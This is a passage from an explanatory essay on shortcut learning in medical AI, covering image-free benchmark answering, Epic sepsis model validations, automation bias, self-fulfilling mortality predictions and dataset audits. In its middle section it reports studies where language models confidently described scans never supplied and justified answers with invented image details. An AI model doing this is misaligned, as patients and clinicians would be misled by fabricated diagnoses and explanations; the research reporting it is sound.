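Some of the clues were in the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image dropped from 37.7% to 20%. With the image, the same change made the questions easier and raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%. The models may also have seen some of the questions during training, since many are public.

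*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) found that the length of the answer options can also be a clue to the correct one. It tested 13 configurations of open models on 7,706 questions from six collections. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the complete question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Rewriting the options to remove this difference lowered the accuracy of a larger panel of models, which included versions of GPT-5.4, by 6.6 percentage points.

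#### Descriptions of images that do not exist

Models often don't mention that an image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images that had not been supplied. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent scans and photographs, most of the answers named a disease, and some named one that needed urgent treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore get a diagnosis of melanoma.

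Asadi and colleagues also report that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when tested without the images. Guessing accounts for part of this. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70% with the images could keep 71% of that score by guessing at random. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, the reported counts imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 75% of its accuracy and the newer Gemini 3 Pro about 49%.

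Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark, without any of the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading image-reading models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists. The held-out questions had the same hidden patterns as the training questions, just as held-out records from one hospital contain the same shortcuts as the training records from that hospital.

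#### Whether models use the image when they have it

A model that can answer without an X-ray may still use one when it is available. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the question the same and swapping in another patient's X-ray. If the question was about fluid around the lung, for example, the answer should change when only the first X-ray showed fluid and stay the same when both did.

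The table shows how many of each model's originally correct answers changed.

| Model | New X-ray should change the answer | New X-ray should not change it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 54% | 22% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 54% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 48% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 15% | 14% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0% | 0% |

The first three models clearly used the image, though far from perfectly. Mistral Small 4 changed its answer about equally often in both cases, and LLaVA-Med answered yes to everything. Accuracy alone can fail to reveal whether a model uses the image. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, a text-only version of MedGemma answered yes almost every time and scored 91.8%, higher than Gemma 4 scored with the X-rays. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

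Removing questions that models can answer without the image makes a test harder but also biases it. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated 74% of MedXpertQA. With five options per question, three models guessing independently would eliminate 49% even if the text held no clues. The 1,000 questions that Wang and colleagues kept show a similar effect. Text-only accuracy on them was 5.2%, far below chance, so the selection seems to favour questions whose text misleads the models. Scores on such sets are useful for comparing models but underestimate how well the models would do on ordinary questions.

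Using the text is sometimes reasonable. Radiologists also read the patient's history, and a cough with fever makes pneumonia more likely. But a doctor who asks a model for a second opinion on an X-ray already knows about the cough. If the model's answer comes from the text, it repeats what the doctor knew, much as a risk score based on a chaplain's visit does.

### Models trained on sequences of hospital events

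Some developers apply the same kind of training to hospital events instead of words. They turn each admission, test result, drug, procedure and diagnosis into a token, put the tokens in time order and train a network to predict the next one. To estimate a patient's risk of death, a user can have the model generate 100 possible continuations of the record and count how many end in death.

If the hospital records chaplain visits and the developer keeps every event, each visit becomes a token. If the training records followed the pattern at Duke, the model would tend to predict death much more often after a chaplain token, even if the patient's blood pressure and laboratory results had not changed. Because the model's task is to predict every event, it would also learn when staff tend to call the chaplain, and its forecasts would reflect both the course of the illness and the hospital's habits.

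A model of this type predicts each token from earlier tokens only, but this prevents leakage only if the time stamps are accurate. Billing codes dated to the admission, for example, would still leak the final diagnoses.

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* used only the first 48 hours, which removes late events but not early decisions such as the priest's visit in the Cambridge data. To exclude those, a developer would have to classify thousands of event types by whether they describe the patient's body or the staff's response. Training on every event is supposed to avoid that manual work.

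### Whether medical knowledge solves the problem

A language model may have an advantage over a network trained only on hospital events because its training text describes what chaplains do. It could therefore identify the visit as a result of a poor prognosis rather than a cause of death. If so, a doctor could tell it to assess the patient's condition without relying on what the staff had already concluded.

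The experiments on drug use give this idea some support, since explicit instructions and step-by-step reasoning reduced the errors. But medical training did not reliably help. Med42, which was adapted for medicine, made more false reports about drinkers than the general Llama 3.1 model did with the same number of examples (66.9% versus 48.3%). The two models come from slightly different versions of Llama, so the adaptation may not be the cause of the difference.

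A language model can even get a case wrong because it resembles a familiar one. Mount Sinai describes experiments in which Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) altered well-known puzzles and ethics cases and gave them to several commercial language models. In the original version of one case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. The researchers changed it so that the parents had already agreed, but many of the models still recommended overriding a refusal. In another, some models answered that a surgeon was a boy's mother although the text identified the surgeon as his father. The hospital's announcement does not name the models or give error rates, so it is unclear how common the mistake is.

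A chaplain's visit could cause the same kind of mistake. A model may have learned that chaplains often visit the dying and fail to account for a statement that this hospital sends one to every new patient.

General medical knowledge also does not guarantee good predictions of death. *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues, 2026) used records of 2,254 heart failure stays at a Paris hospital to predict which patients would die within three months of discharge. Models trained on the hospital's own outcomes did best when they combined notes with measurements and other coded data. Language models that were given only instructions, without this training, were inconsistent, and they did worse with the coded data than with the notes alone. This suggests they had trouble weighing different kinds of evidence, which a doctor would be asking them to do with a chaplain's note.

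A model's explanation of its answer can't establish whether it relied on a shortcut. Asadi and colleagues found that models justified their answers with details from images they had never received, in language that looked like real reasoning about a picture. Wang and colleagues found that some models often mentioned arrows and circles drawn on medical images but lost little accuracy when the researchers removed them. A model could write that it had disregarded the chaplain's visit while still giving a higher risk because of it, or mention the visit without relying on it.

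Whether a model should use a chaplain's visit depends on the purpose of the prediction, even if the model fully understands what the visit means. Its medical knowledge can help only if the request makes clear whether the doctor wants the overall risk of death or signs of deterioration that the staff have missed.

None of these experiments tested a chaplain's note directly. A simple test would give a model three versions of the same patient's notes: one without a chaplain visit, one with a visit the family requested, and one with a visit every patient receives. A model that accounted for why the visit predicts death would predict a higher risk only for the second version. If asked to assess only the patient's physical condition, it would give the same answer for all three.

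## How a shortcut becomes a recommendation

A shortcut can't affect a patient until a hospital installs the model and somebody acts on its output. Usually the model first scores well on past records and then goes through a second test on similar data. The hospital then connects the model to its record system and chooses a threshold above which the model triggers an alert. A clinician responds, the response becomes part of the patient's record, and the developer may train the next version of the model on that record.

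The Epic Sepsis Model is a good example because researchers have examined it at several of these steps. Its maker, Epic Systems, also makes the patient record system that held 42% of the American acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 from each patient's record every 15 to 20 minutes. The first version came out in 2018 and spread to hundreds of hospitals.

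### From past records to installation

Epic developed and validated the first version of its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on studies at three sites.

Those figures depended on clinicians' decisions in two ways. Epic's label came from billing codes, so a patient counted as having sepsis only if someone had recognised and coded it. The inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection. Anyone who read the list of inputs could have suspected a shortcut like the chaplain's visit, but the model was proprietary, and outside researchers complained that it was opaque.

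As with chest drains, testing at more hospitals does little to expose this shortcut, because doctors everywhere give antibiotics for suspected sepsis. Testers can detect it only by leaving out the predictions that the model made after doctors had acted.

Health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. This is risky because the accuracy of the first version of Epic's sepsis model varied a great deal. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, by researchers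 at Northwell Health, found a pooled AUROC of 0.65, well below the range Epic reported. Almost all the variation in results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance.

### Two tests at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. They used more than billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

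With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. Of its alerts, 843 (12%) were correct. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of those 843 patients, so about one alert in 38 might have led to faster treatment.

Epic objected to the threshold. Healthcare IT News quotes the company as saying that a higher one, with fewer false positives, "would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses". But Michigan's operations committee had chosen 6 for real alerts, and Epic's recommended range was 5 to 8. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and it could not have improved the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. One of the Michigan researchers addresses the larger gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool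 less accurate than claimed*, saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

The 2021 study showed that the model was weak but did not show what it relied on. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They scored the model three times, each time counting fewer of its predictions. The strictest test counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, defined as an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

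| Predictions counted | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row includes predictions made after the patient already had sepsis, which is label leakage. The second row uses the standard test for a sepsis model, which is less fair than it looks because clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria in 85% of the sepsis cases. In the last row, the model ranks patients no better than chance.

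The model is probably better than the 0.47 suggests, though. Kamran and colleagues gave each hospitalisation the highest score it reached in the period counted. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, and their treatment usually began even earlier, while the median stay for patients without sepsis was 86 hours. The researchers seem to have counted the whole stay for patients without sepsis, which would have given those patients far more chances to reach a high score.

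A comparison in the same study helps separate the two effects. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second test and the third, a drop of 0.09, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. Because the simple model did not use current orders, its drop must come from the shorter and earlier records. By this rough estimate, the remaining 0.06 of the Epic model's drop came from losing access to clinicians' orders.

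Jenna Wiens, who led the research, told Becker's Hospital Review that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". An Epic spokesperson responded that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. This doesn't contradict the Michigan result, because an alert that comes after the first blood culture could still help if it prompts a busy team to finish what one doctor started. But the published evidence was mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

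### The alert on the ward

Once a model is in use, the staff who receive its alerts are best placed to notice a shortcut. They can spot an absurd alert, such as a sepsis warning for a patient who is eating lunch and waiting for a lift home. But a shortcut based on clinicians' own decisions mostly produces alerts that seem right. When a doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics, the score rises, and the resulting alert matches what the doctor already suspected. Staff don't complain about these alerts, except to say that they interrupt too often.

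According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, a Michigan hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The complaint is hard to interpret. The new disease may have made the model less accurate, but even accurate alerts are a nuisance on an understaffed ward.

An alert can also come before the official onset of sepsis and still be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases and said when they would have started antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, the definition that many models use as their label. A model could alert six hours before the patient met those criteria and still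 be an hour later than the clinicians' average choice.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of the model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own records, with Sepsis-3 as the label. Its inputs still include drugs given and procedures, which reflect clinicians' decisions.

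Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, using scores that it produced in live use.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before any sign of suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to flag 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
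| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second row matters most because it shows that most of the new version's accuracy does not depend on treatment having begun. Leaving out everything after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered its score by only 0.01 to 0.03. The new version also outperformed the first at every site, and its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians' first action.

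With the new version, staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. A hospital also can't borrow another's threshold. As the third row of the table shows, a patient with a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but at none of the other hospitals. The results leave out patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the score for them. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

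When the Northwell meta-analysis appeared, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that it mostly covered first-generation models, and pointed to the four-site study as independent validation of the current version. That is a fair reply about the second version, but as of August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used the first, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### What clinicians do with a biased prediction

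*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own evidence, is the main reason to doubt developers' frequent claim that a flawed model is safe as long as a clinician makes the final decision. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this claim in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study published in *JAMA*.

Researchers recruited 457 hospital clinicians and showed them written cases of patients with sudden respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the failure. They assessed some cases alone, some with predictions from an ordinary model, and some with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability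 of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted areas on the X-ray.

| What the clinician saw | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy about four times as much as ordinary predictions raised it. The explanations were supposed to help the clinicians catch the bias, since the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the disease. But they recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the lost accuracy, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

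The clinicians worked through cases on a screen. On a ward, they could have examined the patient again or asked a colleague, and they would have had more at stake. Real shortcuts are also rarely as crude as an age limit. But a crude bias should be easier to spot than a subtle one, and highlighting the evidence did not restore most of the accuracy the clinicians had lost. The study is good evidence that clinicians do not reliably filter out a shortcut, though it did not measure harm to patients.

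### Predictions that make themselves come true

After the clinician acts, the patient's outcome goes into the record. That outcome may not expose a bad prediction if the prediction changed the patient's care in a way that made it come true.

Doctors knew about such *self-fulfilling predictions* long before machine learning. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss coma patients for whom a doctor predicts a poor outcome. The team withdraws life support because of the prediction, and the patient dies. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, as when the patient would have died anyway. The record looks the same in both cases, so nobody can use it to tell them apart.

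Suppose a mortality score depends on a single yes-or-no feature, which 200 of 1,000 patients have. With full treatment, 100 of these 200 patients die, as do 80 of the other 800. The score correctly predicts risks of 50% and 10% for the two groups. Once the hospital starts using the score, doctors might see the 50% risk and withhold intensive treatment because it seems futile, or they might treat the same patients more aggressively.

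| | Full treatment, score not in use | Less treatment for high scores | Extra treatment for high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 200 with high scores | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| Deaths among the other 800 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| All deaths | 180 | 240 | 120 |
| AUROC of the score | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Withholding treatment kills 60 people and raises the score's AUROC, because all the extra deaths occur among patients whom the score had ranked as most likely to die. Since saving 60 people lowers the AUROC, a hospital that monitored only that measure would keep the harmful policy and might well drop the one that saved lives.

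van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that this is a general problem and not a trick of the numbers. They consider a model with one yes-or-no feature at a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one, and that now treats only patients whose predicted outcome is above a threshold. They call the model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once it is in use. If the model reserves a treatment for patients with a good outlook, and the treatment never harms anyone, the model is always self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if the patients who lose the treatment would have benefited from it. How accurate the model was on past records makes no difference to either result.

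Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it treats only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model has learned that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit and gives it to those who don't. The model then separates the two groups better than before. In simulations, the researchers found that this can happen without extreme treatment effects, and that the AUROC can rise by more than 0.1.

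#### Whether calibration gives a warning

Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, is more informative than the AUROC here. In the worked example, the score predicts that 50% of the high-scoring patients will die, but 80% do after the change in treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated on the old records and remains so after it starts to guide treatment, either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A model that changes outcomes, for better or worse, should therefore lose calibration, and telling whether it helped or harmed requires checking how many patients died.

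The proof holds only if the model's predictions were accurate for the hospital's patients to begin with, and a shortcut can break that assumption. Suppose the same score, with a chaplain's visit as its feature, is moved to a hospital that sends chaplains to 200 of every 1,000 patients at random. With full treatment, 10% of patients die whether or not they had a visit, so the score's AUROC there is 0.5, no better than chance. If the doctors believe the score, they withhold treatment from the 200 patients with a predicted risk of 50%, and 100 of them die instead of 20. The score is now perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.72. A hospital that first tested the score after starting to use it would find nothing wrong, even though 80 more patients had died because doctors withheld treatment based on a chaplain's visit.

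#### Harm in models and harm in records

The deaths in these examples are invented, and van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data. Researchers have documented less dramatic harm from the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed most cases, set off thousands of false alerts and annoyed nurses enough that one hospital turned the alerts off for a time. None of the Michigan studies reports a patient who died because of it. A sepsis alert also prompts more treatment, so its errors differ in kind from those of a score that doctors use to ration care.

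Deaths from self-fulfilling predictions would be almost impossible to identify in ordinary records, so the lack of documented cases is only weak reassurance. Identifying them would require a comparison with patients who had the same prediction but received treatment anyway.

Self-fulfilling predictions are another possible, though unlikely, explanation for the sepsis model's poor score in 2021. If its alerts had led to early treatment that prevented sepsis, its AUROC would have fallen, as in the last column of the table. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest reading the 2021 result with this in mind. But Kamran and colleagues point out that the 2021 study left out hospitalisations that could have triggered alerts, and its result was still similar to theirs.

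### New records and retraining

The last step is retraining the score on new records that its own use has affected. If the hospital in the worked example does this, the new version will predict an 80% risk of death for patients with the feature. That prediction will be well calibrated, and the case for holding back treatment will look stronger than before.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical version with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%, a group that includes people with failing lungs who have had a stem-cell transplant. ECMO improves over the years, but the hospital never finds out that these patients could now survive, because none of them gets the machine.

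A milder form of the loop is built into some labels. By the Sepsis-3 definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, a patient has sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, the patient counts as a case of sepsis and the alert counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but they found no rise in sepsis after the new version went live. That is only partly reassuring, because all four health systems had already been running alerts from the first version. The old records used for comparison and for training the new version may already have contained the effect.

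The Epic Deterioration Index, a score that warns when a hospital patient is getting worse, has the same weakness. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a study at Stanford Hospital, lists the events the score predicts: a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or death. If a hospital sends the alert directly to the rapid response team, the alert itself can cause the call that the score is meant to predict.

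*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that an earlier prediction may have influenced. Developers could also train models on data from patients whose doctors had no access to a prediction, or who received treatment despite a bad one. Both ideas leave less data for training, and both require the hospital to record who saw which score and when. Monitoring after installation could help only if it covers treatment and deaths as well as accuracy, but van Amsterdam and colleagues find that American and European regulators' guidance mostly concerns accuracy.

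### Alerts followed by fewer deaths

Several recent studies found that patients did better after hospitals introduced alerts, even though some of those alerts came from models with modest performance scores and inputs that partly reflect clinicians' decisions.

RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a hospital group in New Jersey, announced that deaths among high-risk patients had fallen from 23.1% to 18.6% after 11 of its hospitals began sending Epic Deterioration Index alerts straight to rapid response teams. The index has a pooled AUROC of 0.79 in the Northwell meta-analysis. The paper behind the announcement, by Nahass, Hanna and colleagues in *NEJM AI*, covered 23,132 high-risk patients and compared outcomes before and after the system went live. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

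A before-and-after comparison can't separate the alert's effect from that of everything else that changed. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjustment for how ill the patients were, so part of the improvement came from patients being less ill in the second period. The adjustment may have missed other differences. For instance, if nurses who know about the score record more observations, patients who are less ill may reach the high-risk category and lower its death rate. The researchers credit the whole package, including staff training and a direct line to the response teams, rather than the algorithm alone.

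In the Stanford study, the same score instead triggered an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, who met and worked through a checklist. According to the study's published summary, the intervention was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in the combined risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest among 9,938 patients. A call to the response team counted as a failure at Stanford but as the system working properly in New Jersey, so deaths are a safer measure for comparing such programmes.

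There is similar evidence for the sepsis model. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint from a single health system, compared outcomes in 14,254 encounters after clinicians could see the score with the predictions of a model trained on earlier patients. Inpatient mortality was 1.21% instead of the predicted 1.82%, and doctors used fewer antibiotics than predicted. These improvements seem too large for the alert alone to explain. Warnings about one condition would have had to prevent a third of all expected inpatient deaths, and the period with the alert lasted only four months. The predicted mortality is based on old records, so it will be too high if care improved for any other reason.

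The best evidence comes from a trial that assigned the model at random, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. The death rate was 0.55% in units with the warning system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Stays were also shorter.

This trial is interesting because its system used what nurses were writing in the record instead of the usual vital signs and laboratory values, which had given mixed results in earlier warning systems. These notes partly reflect how worried the nurse is, so by the standards of the earlier sections the system was drawing on clinicians' own judgement. But doctors don't always hear about a nurse's worry, or about a chaplain's visit, and a model that passes on that information gives them something new. The trial is a strong reason not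 to reject a feature merely because it came from a clinician's judgement. The test should be whether the person who receives the alert already knew what the feature reveals.

### Mortality scores that prompt a conversation

Some hospitals use a mortality score to remind doctors to ask seriously ill patients what they want, as with the Stanford and OSF HealthCare models described earlier. Epic also sells a score for this purpose, the End-of-Life Care Index, which had a pooled AUROC of 0.76 in the Northwell meta-analysis. That is not impressive, but a wrong prediction has different consequences when the score is used as a reminder.

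Let *p* be the predicted risk of death, *B* the benefit of acting when the patient is in fact dying, and *C* the cost of acting when the patient is not. Acting is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

An unneeded conversation takes some time and perhaps leads to a bad evening. If missing a needed one is nine times as bad, the doctor should start the conversation at any risk above 10%. Withholding intensive care from someone who would have survived is far worse than giving it to someone who dies anyway. If it is 99 times as bad, the doctor should withhold it only at a risk above 99%. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% should get both the conversation and intensive care, and a shortcut that wrongly raised the prediction from 15% to 30% would change neither decision.

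Shortcuts do more damage when they produce a low score. A score that depends on an earlier palliative-care code or a chaplain's visit will not prompt the doctor when a patient is dying and nobody has recognised it. That patient is no worse off than without the score, unless the doctor takes the missing prompt as a sign that there is no hurry.

A conversation can also make a prediction come true. Some patients will choose comfort care and die sooner than they would have with aggressive treatment, which will make the score look more accurate. That is fine if the choice reflects what the patient values. But if the doctor opens by quoting an 80% risk of death that came from a shortcut, the patient may turn down treatment that would have worked. It is safer to use the score only to decide whom the doctor talks to, and to have the doctor work out the prognosis separately before discussing it.

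## Tests that reveal a shortcut

Developers and hospitals can test for shortcuts in the training data, in the finished model and in live use. Each test misses some kinds of shortcut, and most can also flag a legitimate feature, so someone who knows how the hospital works has to interpret the results.

### Auditing the data before training

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method for finding possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed it from *Data AUDIT* (2023), which worked only on images. G-AUDIT examines *attributes*, recorded facts about patients or how staff collected the data, such as age or the year of an image. A model can use an attribute as a shortcut only if the attribute is associated with the label and the model can recognise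 it from the input. G-AUDIT scores the first property as *utility* and the second as *detectability*.

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label *Y*:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, and H(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the Duke table, the uncertainty about whether a patient dies in intensive care is 0.32 bits. Knowing whether a chaplain visited reduces it to 0.13 bits, so the visit's utility is 0.19 bits, or 58% of the original uncertainty. If chaplains visited every patient, the utility would be zero. (G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance and for the number of categories.)

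To measure detectability, the auditor does the following:

1. Divide the patients into several groups.
2. Train a model on all but one group to predict the attribute from the input, such as the image or the text of a note.
3. Use it to predict the attribute for the remaining group, and repeat until every patient has a prediction.
4. Calculate the mutual information between the predicted and the true attributes.

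If a disease is more common at one hospital and visible on an X-ray, a model could partly guess the hospital by recognising the disease. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate models for patients with and without the disease. They don't do this when the inputs affect the outcome, because selecting patients by outcome can create a false association. Among patients who died, for example, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in the whole population.

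The researchers first audited a public collection of 25,331 skin images, in which the task was to distinguish malignant from benign lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

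Image size has no medical meaning, but it can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. A network could recover the original height even after all the images had been resized to the same dimensions. Skin colour had no utility, so a model would gain nothing by using it as a shortcut, but the model might still work better on some skin colours than others.

The second audit covered 5,201 passages from clinical notes at Johns Hopkins. The task was to judge whether wording such as "the patient claims" was stigmatising. In two of the three versions of the task, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, because all obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

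For the third audit, Drenkow and colleagues predicted death from the MIMIC-III intensive care records of 34,386 patients. Highly detectable attributes included a missing temperature reading, the use of a ventilator and the use of drugs that raise blood pressure. A model that receives a table with a ventilator column can obviously detect the ventilator, so this result is less revealing than it may seem.

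The researchers also estimated how much a shortcut could hurt a model's performance. They added an artificial attribute that was fully detectable, varied how closely it matched the label, and tested the trained models on data where it always indicated the wrong label. When the artificial attribute matched the label as closely as some real attributes did, the AUROC fell by as much as 0.2. This is a worst case because the test data reversed the correlation, whereas a hospital that sends chaplains to everyone only removes the link between visits and death.

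G-AUDIT can examine only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would have found known shortcuts such as chest drains automatically, but a radiologist first had to label the drains in the images. Because G-AUDIT scores attributes separately, it could also miss ten test orders that are weak predictors individually but together reveal a doctor's suspicion. An attribute can also score highly on both measures without being a shortcut. Low blood pressure would do so in many mortality datasets and is a valid feature, so the researchers say that experts still have to judge each flagged attribute.

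### Feature rankings and explanations

Developers can rank a trained model's inputs by how much they influence its predictions. The Cambridge team found the priest's visit this way. Ranking works well when one strange input has a large influence and somebody reads far enough down the list to notice it.

Ranking features by weight works badly when several entries reflect the same decision. Suppose that when staff conclude a patient is dying, they record it in six entries that always appear together, and that a logistic regression must add 3 to these patients' log-odds of death to fit the data. Developers usually penalise the sum of the squared weights to prevent memorisation. A single weight of 3 would have a penalty of 9, while six weights of 0.5 have a total penalty of only 1.5, so the model spreads the effect over all six entries. Each entry then multiplies the odds of death by only 1.65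 and ranks below a breathing-rate feature with a weight of 0.8, even though the six together multiply the odds by about 20.

Adding up the contributions of related entries helps. The preprint on test orders did this when it attributed 41% of some sepsis predictions to ordering features. However, somebody has to decide in advance which entries belong together.

A high rank also does not show that a model uses a feature sensibly. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) compared rankings with how models responded when a patient's measurements changed. Glucose and temperature ranked high for a recurrent network that predicted death. But its prediction hardly changed when glucose became dangerously abnormal, and it responded to a very low temperature but not to a very high one. Oxygen saturation ranked only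 15th, and the network hardly responded to it. A ranking summarises a feature's influence on predictions across the patients in the data, few of whom have extreme values. The network also received markers showing whether staff had measured each value, so part of a measurement's importance could come from the decision to take it.

Explanations of individual predictions have similar weaknesses. In the *JAMA* study, highlighting areas on X-rays did little to protect clinicians from biased predictions, and language models have justified diagnoses with details of images they never received. An explanation can suggest which feature to investigate, but a feature it omits may still have influenced the prediction.

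### Training on the suspect features alone

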